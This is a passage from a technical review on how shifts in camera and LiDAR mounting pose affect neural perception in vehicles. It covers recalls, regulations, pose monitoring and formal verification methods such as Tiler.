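1. Divide the space around the car into small cubes and count how often each contains a car, road, building, empty air and so on.
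2. Compute each cube's entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the frequency of each kind of content. Entropy is zero if the content never changes and high if it is hard to predict.
3. Trace the beams of a candidate placement, average the entropy of the cubes they cross, and put a minus sign in front. A higher score is supposed to mean a better placement.
4. Draw a batch of candidates at random, shift the search towards those with the highest scores, and repeat.

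A LiDAR whose beams crossed only cubes that are always empty would detect nothing, yet the formula would give it zero, the best possible score. Among the sensible placements that Li and colleagues tried, higher scores tended to go with better detection. The score is therefore useful as a rule of thumb, but the information theory behind it does not justify it.

Li and colleagues compared the optimised placement with seven others in CARLA, training separate networks for each. For the CenterPoint detector, precision for cars rose only slightly, from 56.4% with the best existing placement to 57.1% with the optimised one. For a LiDAR-only BEVFusion, it rose from 52.5% to 53.0%. In simulated snow, one network that labels every point scored 17.6% with the optimised placement, lower than with any of the seven others.

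Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how far their placement's score can be from the best possible score. The bound includes the full difference between the best and worst scores on the search grid, so even the worst placement on the grid would satisfy it. It applies only to the score, not to a network's output.

### A fixed network and a new height

Retraining hides how moving the sensor affects an existing network, which is what matters for verification. Some evidence of this effect comes from running a detector on a dataset recorded with a different vehicle. Such datasets can also measure height from different origins. Height zero is at road level in Waymo and at the sensor in KITTI and nuScenes, so researchers usually shift the point clouds to a common origin before testing.

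*GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025) measures detection performance without that shift, using a Voxel R-CNN detector trained on nuScenes and tested on KITTI. The table gives average precision for 3D boxes.

| Input to the detector | Heights aligned | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point coordinates | No | 20.8% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| Point coordinates | Yes | 28.8% | 18.7% | 15.8% |
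| Local shape (GBlobs) | No | 55.1% | 33.2% | 24.6% |
| Local shape (GBlobs) | Yes | 54.0% | 33.2% | 25.7% |

Aligning the heights nearly doubled the ordinary detector's mean precision, from 11.2% to 21.1%. A vertical offset in the coordinates is therefore enough to seriously reduce precision, and if a vehicle's sensor moved unnoticed, nobody would know to correct the offset.

Malić and colleagues attribute the damage to the detector's use of absolute position. During training, cars always appear at much the same height, so a network can learn to expect a car wherever points lie at that height and pay less attention to their shape. Their remedy, GBlobs, replaces the coordinates of each small group of points with a description of how the points are spread around their mean μ:

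Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ

Here the pᵢ are the N points in the group, and the matrix Σ on the left is their covariance. Adding 30 cm to every height shifts μ by the same amount and leaves Σ unchanged, which explains why alignment made almost no difference in the last two rows. This does not guarantee robustness, because each group's cell in a 3D grid is still available to the network, a tilt rotates Σ, and a real change of height also changes which points the sensor records.

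Aligning the heights does not remove every vertical error. When Malić and colleagues trained the ordinary detector on Waymo and tested it on KITTI with the heights aligned, its precision for cars was 66.7% when they compared boxes only from above, but 19.3% in full 3D. Many boxes were evidently in the right place on the road but had the wrong vertical position or height. With GBlobs, the 3D figure was 78.8%.

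Transfer between datasets cannot show how much of the remaining loss comes from height. Malić and colleagues list results for CenterPoint detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another. A detector trained on the Chinese ONCE dataset scored 43.0% on KITTI, close to the 47.4% of a detector trained on KITTI itself. But the KITTI detector scored only 9.9% on ONCE, where the ONCE detector scored 60.2%. The difference in sensor height is the same both ways, so most of that imbalance must have other causes. For example, KITTI has labels only for the area in front of the car. The number of beams matters too. A detector trained on nuScenes, which has about 25,000 points per scan compared with about 118,000 for KITTI, scored only 12.6% on KITTI.

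### A fixed network and a new placement

*The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) describes a 2025 contest in which entrants had to detect objects with LiDAR placements their networks had not been trained on, without retraining for each one. The data came from CARLA. Entrants could use four placements for training and validation, and the test used six others, whose positions the organisers kept secret. The organisers' baseline, a LiDAR-only BEVFusion, scored 60.5%, and the winning entry scored 78.4%.

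Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025) won and describe their entry in a second paper titled *GBlobs*. Their detector reached 90.7% on the four known placements. The final version had more training data but scored 12 points lower on the six secret placements. Some of that gap may come from differences between the validation and test scenes. This can't be ruled out, because nobody has published results for networks trained on the secret placements.

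The method is also limited at long range, because computing a useful covariance takes at least three neighbouring points and distant objects often have fewer. Beyond 30 m, their entry therefore switched to a second detector that uses ordinary coordinates. This brings back the dependence on absolute position at the distances where a vehicle needs the earliest warning.

In another track of the contest, networks trained on recordings from cars had to work on drones and four-legged robots, a far larger change of viewpoint. Entrants could adapt their networks with unlabelled recordings from the new platform. The winner's precision in detecting cars was 64.2% when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 50%, but 25.4% when the required overlap was 70%.

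The closest comparison on real road vehicles comes from the Japanese company TIER IV. In *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) recorded data in Japan with a robotaxi and a small autonomous bus and labelled both sets by the same rules. The taxi has a 128-beam LiDAR on its roof and several 16-beam units around it. The bus has LiDARs at the front, rear and front corners because a single roof sensor would leave large blind areas beside its tall, box-shaped body.

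A CenterPoint detector trained on the taxi scored 53.1% on the bus data, while one trained on the bus scored 62.0%. The gap of about 9 points is the loss from moving a fixed network from one real vehicle to the other, but placement alone may account for only part of it because the LiDARs also differ in number and type. The taxi's detector did worst on other buses, at 36.4%.

Training on data from both vehicles raised the score on the bus data to 64.5%, and further training on the bus data alone raised it to 65.6%. Tanaka and colleagues got the higher score by updating only the middle layers, which extract spatial patterns, and freezing the layers that encode the points and output the boxes. Joint training also raised the score on the taxi data from 58.6% to 63.3%, so part of the gain probably comes from having more data rather than from adapting to a new placement.

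## Mounting variation in vehicles on the road and what safety rules ask

A proof over a pose range B applies to a vehicle only if its sensors stay within B. Researchers can shift a simulated camera by any amount, but on the road the range depends on where manufacturers mount the sensors, how the vehicle sits on its suspension and what work is done on it in workshops.

### Where changes of pose come from

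Camera height changes a lot when a manufacturer uses the same camera in several models. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-489* (2023), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists the same part number for the forward cameras of the Models S, X and Y. The Model X is roughly 25 cm taller than the Model S. If the camera rises with the roof, from 1.3 m to 1.55 m, software that still assumes the lower height calculates that a car 30 m away is 25 m away.

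Mounting varies much more with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, because owners attach the device themselves to the windscreens of several hundred car models. According to its settings screen, owners should mount the device within 4° to the left or right, 5° up and 9° down. The software estimates the actual angles while driving and corrects the images for them. The correction is designed to handle angles within these limits, but they are not a proven pose range.

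Loads cause smaller changes, but the software may not detect them. If luggage lowers the rear of a car by 5 cm and the wheelbase is 2.8 m, the body pitches up by 1.0° and a camera midway between the axles drops by 2.5 cm. For the car 30 m ahead, the drop changes the computed distance by only half a metre, and the tilt changes it far more. Hard braking tilts the body the other way, which increases the computed distance when the car needs to stop. If the front sinks by 3 cm and the rear rises by 3 cm, the camera pitches down by 1.2° and the computed distance grows to about 56 m.

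UN Regulation No 131 covers emergency braking in lorries and buses. Its 2014 text on EUR-Lex notes that vehicles without air suspension at the rear axle need advanced sensor technology to allow for variation in pitch.

Repairs can also move a sensor. S&P Global says that fitting larger wheels, replacing the radiator or even repairing the windscreen can upset calibration. Many forward cameras sit on a bracket attached to the windscreen. In *Is ADAS really helping the driver?*, Ramagwede, who heads South Africa's Automobile Association, says that normal tolerances in the glass and bracket leave the camera pointing in a different direction after a replacement. Neither source gives the change in degrees. For scale, Tesla's service manual says that one full turn of the wrench that adjusts a forward camera changes its pitch by 0.5° to 1.5°. An uncorrected downward tilt of that size would make an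 object 30 m away appear to be 37 to 69 m away.

### Calibration in the factory and the workshop

Some workshops physically adjust the camera. Tesla's technicians open a preview in which a blue horizontal line should align with the top of a piece of tape. If the line falls outside two green limits, they turn the camera until the line falls between them.

Other systems correct only the stored numbers. *Spurhalte- und Notbremsassistent*, from the trade magazine eurotransport, describes a lorry calibration in which a reflector stands 1.70 m in front of the camera, parallel to the rear axle and centred on it. The lane-keeping camera has no adjusting screws, so software measures its deviation and stores it. The camera stays tilted, and the network still receives images from an unfamiliar angle. Turning the camera back avoids this problem, which matters because CVT did badly in simulation even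 with the correct new parameters.

The reflector's position has a tolerance of 10 to 20 mm. An error of that size in its distance has little effect, but at a range of 1.70 m the same error in its height would cause a pitch error of 0.3° to 0.7°. A dip in the workshop floor under the reflector has the same effect. The vehicle therefore has to stand on level ground, with the correct tyre pressures and its suspension at driving height. Carglass (2026) is testing a mobile system, developed with Bosch, that is meant to compensate for ground sloping by up to 8° lengthwise and 3° sideways. Those slope limits do not indicate how accurate the resulting calibration is.

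### Calibration while driving

Self-calibration needs no target. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects appear to stream outwards from a single point in the image, which marks the direction of travel. If the camera points down by θ and to the right by ψ, and both angles are small, that point lies at

u₀ = c_x − f · tan ψ
v₀ = c_y − f · tan θ

where (c_x, c_y) is the image centre and f the focal length in pixels. Software can track many points over many frames, find (u₀, v₀) and solve for the two angles. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of 3 pixels in locating the point gives an angular error of 0.17°, which turns 30 m into about 32 m.

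Another method uses the vanishing point, where the lane lines would meet if extended. On a straight, flat road, this point coincides with (u₀, v₀) when the car drives parallel to the lane. But if the road ahead starts to climb by 1°, the vanishing point moves up by 17 rows, as it would if the camera had tilted down by 1°. The direction of travel is not affected by this error because it depends on the road under the car.

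Neither equation contains the camera's height, and roll barely moves a point near the image centre. NVIDIA's software therefore needs a bend in the road to estimate roll and tracked points on the ground to estimate height. The motion of those points gives only the ratio of speed to height, so the software also needs the car's speed from its wheel sensors. If an owner fits tyres 3% larger than the software assumes, the car travels 3% faster than those sensors indicate. The estimated height is then 3% too low, at 1.36 m instead of 1.40 m.

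Calibration against a workshop target measures the camera's angle only as the vehicle stands that day. Self-calibration measures the angle relative to the direction of travel, so after a few minutes it can also detect the tilt from a full boot. Averaging over minutes reduces noise but also removes the brief tilt during braking.

### Failures traced to camera aim

Tesla found in May 2023 that a growing number of new cars had forward cameras with a pitch outside its specification. The resulting recall covered 1,337 cars, and Tesla estimated that 80% of them had the defect. The defect could make automatic emergency braking, collision warning and lane keeping unavailable without alerting the driver. Tesla knew of 83 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related, but no crashes. It inspected and adjusted the cameras, narrowed the pitch range allowed in the factory and added a check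 before delivery.

According to NHTSA's file, Tesla identified the affected cars partly from camera pitch data recorded on board, so the measurement that could have triggered a warning was available.

Ford's recalls for the same kind of fault were small. *Front facing camera improperly calibrated* (2020), a copy of the regulator's record, covers 24 Mustangs. Ford recalled another 32, built in February 2022, to realign their cameras, and Ford Authority's *2022 Ford Mustang Recalled Over Misaligned Front Camera Issue* (2022) reports that Ford knew of no accidents or injuries. Four years later, NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V334* (2026) listed only 30 of the 32 as repaired.

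These three recalls cover 1,393 cars, but they are a poor guide to how common misalignment is, because recalls catch mistakes that a factory repeats and miss a bad windscreen replacement that affects a single car. Workshop scans may also miss misalignment. Ramagwede cites the glass company PG Glass, which has a commercial interest in recalibration, as saying that manufacturers' diagnostic scans show no fault code when a recalibration is missing or inaccurate.

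Crash data are unlikely to fill the gap. An impact can bend the bracket or shatter the windscreen that held the camera, so investigators have little chance of working out where it was aimed before the crash. If emergency braking did not activate, the crash may look like one in which the driver braked too late.

Owners' experiences suggest that problems after repairs are common. Cicchino, Zuby and Calvanelli (2024), in *Consumer experiences with crash avoidance feature repairs*, surveyed US owners who had had front crash prevention, blind-spot detection or driver-assistance cameras repaired. According to Fleet Management Weekly, about two thirds of owners whose repair involved a new windscreen had problems afterwards, as did nearly three quarters of those whose repair followed crash damage and fewer than half of those who had other repairs. Problems after windscreen or crash damage were especially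 likely if the workshop had calibrated the system. Workshops may often calibrate badly, or the repairs that need calibration may be the more difficult ones.

The survey relied on owners' reports and did not measure camera angles. Its designer, Alexandra Mueller, works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. According to Autobody News' *IIHS Research Scientist*, which is based on an interview with her, a sample of about 500 owners cannot show how common the problem is among all registered cars.

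IIHS's *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* cites an analysis of Subaru and Honda systems in which the reduction in insurance claims stayed essentially constant even in cars more than five years old. Gradual drift as cars age has evidently not cancelled the average benefit, though the average could hide a small number of cars with badly misaligned sensors.

### What regulations and standards require

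The original text of *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), on emergency braking in cars and vans, requires the vehicle to inform the driver if the system is still uncalibrated after 15 seconds of driving above 10 km/h. The vehicle must also show a warning when it detects a misaligned sensor. The clause gives no angle at which detection becomes compulsory, so a system that detects misalignment poorly has to warn the driver less often. Another clause lists "non-detectable misalignment of sensors" among the situations in which a system might switch itself off, although a system cannot react to misalignment it cannot detect. The UN has since amended the regulation.

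Regulation 152 also requires emergency braking to work at all vehicle loads and sets limits on impact speed for laden and unladen vehicles. Tests in those two conditions cover only two points in the range of pitch that loading can produce.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist with steering and speed together, defines detection range to take into account the deterioration of sensing components over the vehicle's lifetime. Regulations 152 and 171 both treat vehicles as one type only if they share the features that significantly influence the system's performance. The definitions contain no limit in centimetres, so whether a camera 25 cm higher makes a new type is a matter of judgement.

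The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to describe the sensors and their installation on the vehicle. It separates hazards caused by malfunctions from those caused by a system's limited abilities, such as missed detections. A broken camera bracket is a malfunction. If every part works as designed but the network misses a pedestrian because the camera is tilted within the permitted tolerance, the hazard comes from the system's limited abilities.

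New worldwide rules for automated driving leave still more to the manufacturer. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved them in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The version for countries that use UN type approval, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Governments have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and more than a fifth would have to do so to stop it (United Nations notice, 2026).

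According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the drafting group's chairs explained that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The law firm Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft of the parallel global regulation. A proof covering stated angles and heights is therefore not compulsory, but a manufacturer could still offer one as evidence.

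Industry standards also centre on argument and evidence. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by a system's limitations rather than by faults, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, and UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. A proof covering a range of sensor poses could support a case under any of them, provided the manufacturer also shows that the real sensors stay within that range.

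### Joining a proof to a pose monitor

The complete argument has two parts:

1. For every scene state in S and every pose change in B, the network's error is at most ε.
2. A monitor measures the pose during driving, and the vehicle restricts or stops the function before the pose can leave B.

The monitor has to trigger an action. The cars that Tesla recalled had pitch data on board but did not alert the driver.

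Measurement error reduces the usable part of B. Suppose the proof covers pitch within ±b and the monitor is never wrong by more than δ. A reading of b − δ may then correspond to a true pitch of b, so the function has to stop at that reading. With b = 1° and δ = 0.3°, the limit is 0.7°. If δ is larger than 1°, even a reading of zero does not guarantee that the camera is within the proven range.

A manufacturer also wants to avoid stopping the function needlessly. If ordinary loads tilt the vehicle by up to a, readings can reach a + δ, which must not exceed b − δ. The proof therefore has to cover

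b ≥ a + 2δ

For loads that cause up to 1° of tilt and a monitor accurate to 0.3°, that means ±1.6°.

If software uses the measured pitch to rotate each image back to a standard view, only the measurement error remains, so a proof over ±δ is enough, except for the strip that rotation leaves missing at the edge of the image. If the network instead receives the measured pose as an input c, the proof must cover every true pose κ with every c within δ of it.

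A strict limit on δ is hard to obtain. Test drives might show that the error stays below 0.3° in 99.9% of readings, but the remaining 0.1% may cluster in particular places. For example, a monitor based on lane lines could be wrong on every approach to a hill. The same road shape can also cause errors in the perception network, so the monitor and the network may fail together.

The proof must cover the full range of anything the monitor does not measure. That includes roll on a straight motorway and, if the monitor is slow, tilt during braking. Adding the 1.2° of braking tilt to the ±1.6° above gives a range of about ±2.8°, more than 10,000 times the typical angle in the MetaRoom benchmark.

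## Proofs that cover every pose in a small synthetic scene

In a scene simple enough for a few formulas to describe completely, a proof can cover viewing angles that span tens of degrees. Yang and Rinard showed this in 2019 with an algorithm called Tiler, which bounds a network's error on every image that a modelled camera can take. They later added a LiDAR example, a faster way to divide up the poses and a check for images that the proof does not cover. The camera results are the same in the first and last versions.

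### From tiles to an error bound

Tiler replaces a continuum of camera positions with a finite list of small ranges and analyses each range as a whole. For a network that estimates a number, it has five steps:

1. Cut the state space S into small pieces, called tiles, that together cover all of it.
2. For each tile, find the lowest and highest true answers, l and u.
3. For each pixel, find limits that hold for every image the camera can take from within the tile.
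4. Compute the lowest and highest outputs, l′ and u′, that the network can produce for any image within those pixel limits.
5. Combine the two ranges into an error bound for the tile:

e = max(u′ − l, u − l′)

Suppose the camera's true offset in one tile lies between 10.0 and 10.1 units, and the network's output lies between 9.6 and 10.9. The largest possible overestimate is 10.9 − 10.0 = 0.9, and the largest possible underestimate is 10.1 − 9.6 = 0.5, so e is 0.9.

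The bound is sound because it holds in each tile and the tiles cover S. For any state s in a tile, the true answer λ(s) is between l and u. The image of s satisfies the tile's pixel limits, so the network's output f is between l′ and u′. Therefore f − λ(s) is at most u′ − l and λ(s) − f is at most u − l′, and the largest e over all tiles bounds the error everywhere in S. Because this error is measured against the true answer, the bound guarantees correctness and not only robustness. If two camera positions produce the same image, the argument applies to each separately. Limits that are wider than necessary make e larger, but the bound still holds.

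### The road scene

The camera example has a straight, flat road with a centreline and two side lines under a black sky. Yang and Rinard suggest reading one unit of length as about 5 cm, which makes each lane about 2.5 m wide. The camera can sit up to 40 units (2 m) to either side of the centreline and turn up to 60° left or right. Its height stays at 20 units (1 m), and its pitch and roll stay at zero.

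The network estimates the camera's offset and yaw from a 32-by-32-pixel grey image. It is small, with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons. Yang and Rinard trained it on 130,000 rendered images from a slightly wider range of positions than they verified.

The image is far coarser than a driving camera's. At the scene's focal length and pixel size, a pixel near the centre spans about 9°. The top row of road pixels samples the asphalt 12.5 m ahead, and the next row about 4 m ahead. The tyres of a car 30 m away would appear a fifth of a pixel below the horizon.

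To find a pixel's limits, Tiler follows the ray from that pixel to the road. As the camera moves within a tile, the point where the ray meets the road moves over a patch of asphalt. Brightness varies only across the road's width, so the patch's leftmost and rightmost points determine the limits. Those points occur either at a corner of the tile or where the ray points straight across the road, so Tiler has to compute only a few cases. This shortcut depends on the scene, but researchers have since computed pixel limits for richer 3D scenes in proofs about whole driving loops.

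For the network's output, Tiler uses mixed-integer programming, which optimises a quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU neuron y = max(0, x) whose input lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive, becomes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ x − L(1 − a), a = 0 or 1

Setting a = 1 forces y to equal x, and a = 0 forces y to be zero. The constraints therefore describe the neuron exactly, whereas bound propagation usually approximates it. A neuron needs the variable a only if its input can change sign within the tile, so the running time depends heavily on the number of such neurons. The solver minimises and maximises each of the two outputs, so it solves four problems per tile.

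### How large the errors can be

Yang and Rinard used tiles measuring 0.1 units (5 mm) by 0.1°. Covering the whole range took 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles and about 15 hours on 40 processors, or 2.25 processor-seconds per tile.

| | Offset | Yaw |
|---|---|---|
| Proven limit for every position | 12.66 units (63 cm) | 7.13° |
| Proven limit for 99% of positions | 2.65 units (13 cm) | 3.69° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units (46 cm) | 4.08° |

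The network's true worst offset error is therefore between 46 and 63 cm. Yang and Rinard sampled positions at half the tile spacing, which produced roughly four million images. The proof also covers the positions between the samples.

The proof succeeded, but the network is not accurate enough for lane keeping. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 2.5 m lane has 35 cm to spare on each side, which is less than the error already found by sampling. Yang and Rinard compared proven and sampled errors across the scene and found that the network does make large errors in most of the regions where the proven limit is large.

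Part of the gap between 46 and 63 cm comes from the formula for e, which compares extremes that may not occur at the same position. Even a perfect network would get an e of 0.1 units, the width of a tile. The effect can never add more than that, so it explains very little of the 3.5-unit gap. The rest must come from images that satisfy the pixel limits but that no camera position produces, or from real errors that the samples missed.

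The offset and yaw in this example describe the camera relative to the road, so they combine the vehicle's position with the camera's mounting. Suppose a bracket bends 2° to the right on a car that is heading 5° to the right. The camera's yaw is then 7°, which is well within the proven range, and the estimate of that yaw is still off by at most 7.13°. But if the bend goes unnoticed, software that subtracts the old mounting angle will add another 2° of error to its estimate of the car's heading, which the proof does not cover.

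### Choosing the tile size

Smaller tiles give tighter limits because each contains less variation. Yang and Rinard proved that errors stayed below 2.65 units and 3.69° in 13.5% of the space using tiles with sides of 0.4, and in 85.2% using tiles with sides of 0.2. Above 0.2, larger tiles also increased the total running time because many more neurons could switch within each tile.

Adaptive tiling uses small tiles only where they help. It starts with tiles whose sides are 0.2 and splits a tile into four if its error limit is too large or the solver takes more than 5 seconds, stopping at sides of 0.05. More than 80% of the space needed no splitting. Adaptive tiling proved the two thresholds for 99.7% of the space in 9.05 hours, while uniform tiles with sides of 0.05 needed 45.5 hours for the same share.

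### Road signs measured by a LiDAR

In the second example, a network receives a LiDAR scan and decides whether a sign is square, triangular or circular. The sign's head is 10 units across and stands on a pole. The LiDAR sends out 32 by 32 beams from 30 to 60 units away, at an angle of up to 45° to either side. It always faces the sign and stays level with the centre of the sign's head. The example therefore covers changes in the sensor's distance and horizontal angle, but not in its mounting height or tilt.

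For a classifier, each tile either has a proof or does not. The first version of Tiler proved a tile if the lowest possible score for the right shape exceeded the highest possible score for every other shape. The last version directly bounds the difference between the right shape's score and each other score. This can prove more tiles, because the right shape's lowest score and another shape's highest score may not occur on the same scan.

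The simulated distances also contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 units. This noise has no maximum, so no finite limits can cover every scan. Yang and Rinard widened each beam's limits by five standard deviations in both directions, which keeps all 1,024 beams of a scan within the limits with a probability above 99.9%. The remainder works out to about one scan in 1,700, or one every three minutes at ten scans per second. The proof does not cover these scans, though the network may still classify them correctly. Widening the limits to six standard deviations would reduce the rate to about one in 500,000. A real LiDAR also loses some echoes entirely, which this noise model leaves out.

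Yang and Rinard verified an ordinary network and a binarised one, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose neurons output 0 or 1. They used a solver for logical formulas to verify the binarised network.

| Network | Tiles per shape | Time | Share of space proven correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,400 | 17,124 s | 96.9% |
| Ordinary | 21,600 | 35,599 s | 98.6% |
| Ordinary | Adaptive | 7,563 s | 98.6% |
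| Binarised | 5,400 | 34.9 s | 96.3% |
| Binarised | 21,600 | 180.9 s | 98.3% |
| Binarised | Adaptive | 34.8 s | 98.3% |

Binarising the network made verification 200 to 500 times faster and reduced the proven share by less than one percentage point.

The ordinary network is provably correct for triangles at every position in the range. This may be because fewer beams hit a triangle than hit the other shapes. At a distance of 60 units, neighbouring beams land 1.5 units apart, so about 44 hit a square head seen from the front, 35 hit a circular one and 19 hit a triangular one. Squares and circles are therefore harder to tell from each other than from triangles.

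The network may still be correct on a tile without a proof. Yang and Rinard examined several misclassified scans that the solver had found within the limits. Some looked nothing like the true shape, and no sensor position would have produced them. Others looked like the true shape, which suggests a real weakness in the network.

Tiler can handle 1,024 beams partly because each tile requires only one classification. A proof that a vehicle stays safe has to cover many control steps, and its bounds widen at each step. The racing-car paper *Case Study* (2019) reports that such proofs could handle around 40 LiDAR rays, compared with 1,081 in a typical scan.

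### Images outside the proven set

Tiler stores the pixel limits of every tile, so software can check whether the proof applies to a new image while the network is in use. If the image satisfies the limits of at least one tile, the network's output must lie between that tile's l′ and u′. The software can also look up the error bounds of all the tiles that contain the image. The largest of these bounds is often far below the overall limit, since 99% of positions have a bound under 13 cm.

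Searching all 960,000 tiles took about a second per image. Yang and Rinard shortened the search by using the network's estimate. For any image the modelled camera can take, the true offset is within 12.66 units of the estimate and the true yaw within 7.13°. Only about 4% of the tiles lie within these bounds, so the search time fell to 0.04 seconds, a 26-fold improvement. The shorter search cannot miss a valid image.

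They tested the check on 500 valid images, 500 images with random noise added to each pixel and 500 images of a wider road with a double centreline. It classified all 1,500 correctly. An earlier test by Yang and Rinard also produced no errors. It used 1,000 images of each kind, and its new scene was a road with lanes 60 units wide instead of 50. Finding no misses in 500 images is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.6%. Neither test included images from a camera that had been raised, lowered or tilted, which is the change that matters most here.

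The check would reject almost any real photograph. The modelled sky is always black, so both limits are zero for every pixel in the upper half of the image, and a single sky pixel with a brightness of 1 out of 255 puts a photograph outside all the tiles. The limits are equally strict for asphalt pixels that no painted line can reach within a tile. These rejections are correct because the proof does not apply to such photographs, but a system that rejected every image would be useless.

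The scene leaves out road width, asphalt brightness and fixed lens distortion, which would be easy to add because they have simple formulas, though each quantity that varies adds a dimension to the state space. Cracks, shadows, worn paint and a lorry hiding the side line are much harder to add, because a few numbers can't describe every form they take. Wider pixel limits could allow for some of this variation, as they do for noise in the LiDAR example, but they would also admit more impossible images and so raise the proven error.

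### The cost of adding height and pitch

Adding height and pitch to the road scene, with 100 steps each, would multiply the number of tiles by 10,000. If each tile still took the same time to solve, the original 600 processor-hours would become 6 million, or 17 years on the same 40 processors.

Narrower ranges require less computation. Covering a pitch range of ±2.8° in tiles of 0.1° takes 56 steps, and covering a height range of ±5 cm in tiles of 5 mm takes 20. Together, these multiply the computation by 1,120, bringing it to 672,000 processor-hours, or almost two years on 40 processors. Adding roll within ±1° would multiply this by another 20. Forward offset would add no computation, because the modelled road looks the same everywhere along its length.

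These figures are probably too low for uniform tiles. When four quantities vary within a tile instead of two, more pixels change and each changes by more. More neurons can then switch, which slows the solver. The limits also include more impossible images, which raises e. Keeping the same error bound might require smaller tiles in every dimension.

Adaptive tiling would avoid some of the extra computation. It saved a factor of five with two dimensions and might save a factor of about 25 with four if the saving grew in proportion to the number of tiles avoided, but nobody has measured this. Each split would also produce 16 new tiles instead of four.

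Binarised networks could save more computing time. A speed-up of 200 to 500 times, as in the LiDAR example, would cut 672,000 processor-hours to between 1,300 and 3,400. However, Yang and Rinard used binarised networks only to classify signs, and estimating a camera's position to within a few centimetres may need more precise arithmetic.

Verifiers have also improved since 2019. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about a VGG16 image classifier and 61 of 72 about a YOLO object detector, both far larger than the road network. The α,β-CROWN method can return exact output limits for a network made only of ReLU and linear layers, such as the road network, though MathWorks warns that this takes significantly more memory and time.

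Each competition question concerns small changes to one image, and each network has only dozens of questions. The narrower four-dimensional road problem has about 1.1 billion tiles. Finishing it in a week would require solving nearly 1,800 per second. The tiles are independent, so many processors can work on them at once.

Mixed-integer programming already gives the exact output range for the images that satisfy the pixel limits, so a faster solver alone would not narrow that range. The range is too wide because some of those images are impossible, and narrowing it without changing the tile size requires a description that excludes them.

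### Keeping the pose as a variable

One way to exclude impossible images is to make the camera part of the network. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) does this for an aircraft that lands using a camera. It rewrites the pinhole camera as a ReLU network with weights set by hand and connects it to the network that controls the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's state as its input, so a verifier can search over states directly, and each state produces only the image that the modeled camera would capture from it. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) had similarly combined equations for a LiDAR scan with those for a robot's controller.

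*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends correctness guarantees to all six pose numbers, including height and pitch. Its networks estimate the camera's pose relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking. A fixed model of the camera generates the training images and is also the basis for a limit on the trained network's error. In tests with real images of a traffic sign, the errors stayed within that limit.

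The guarantee holds only within a bounded range of poses from which the whole object is visible. Each pixel is either black or white, and only a limited number of pixels may differ from the model's prediction. Poses that produce the same image must lie close together. A plain octagon, for example, looks the same after a roll of 45°, so the permitted range of roll must exclude one of the two orientations. For scenes that contain other objects, Santa Cruz and colleagues add a detector, with its own guarantee, that finds the target before the network estimates the pose.

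*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) bounds the pose without a trained network. The method divides the six-dimensional pose range into boxes and computes in advance which pixels the target could cover from anywhere in each box. When a real image arrives, the software discards every box inconsistent with it, then uses the positions of the target's corners to shrink the remaining boxes. If the image noise stays within the assumed limits, the true pose must lie in what remains.

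For a simulated aircraft approaching a runway marked "30", 5,979 boxes were enough, and they took less than two hours to compute on a laptop processor. This is equivalent to about four divisions per dimension, compared with 800 and 1,200 in the road scene. The boxes can be this large because the method records how each corner moves with the pose, instead of only separate limits for each pixel. After about 3 seconds per image, the remaining region averaged 0.16% of the pose range by volume. It contained the true pose in all 100 tests.

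This result is less precise than the volume figure suggests, because the volume is measured in six dimensions. A region with 0.16% of the volume would still span 34% of each range if it had shrunk equally in every direction. For pitch, which varied over 10° in this test, that would be 3.4°. The actual regions may be narrower in some directions and wider in others.

Ladner and colleagues also tested the method on 138 real images of a slow-moving-vehicle sign, taken with an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness and picks out edges well. The remaining region contained the true pose every time and averaged 5.5% of the volume for raw images and 1.2% after simple noise removal. The guarantee assumes that noise never hides an edge of the sign and affects at most 1% of the pixels. They chose the 1% figure from measurements, so it would have to be measured again for a camera in heavy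 rain or glare.

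## Proofs about photographs of flat surfaces seen from a moved camera

Tiler's road has a black sky and perfect paint, so its proofs cover almost no real photographs. Another approach starts from a real photograph and computes what the camera would have recorded from a slightly different pose. If the photographed surface is flat, geometry determines the value of every pixel still in view. Nobody has to model cracks or worn paint, because the photograph already contains them. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every pose in a given range. A successful proof guarantees robustness only for that photograph.

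### Proofs for shifted and rotated images

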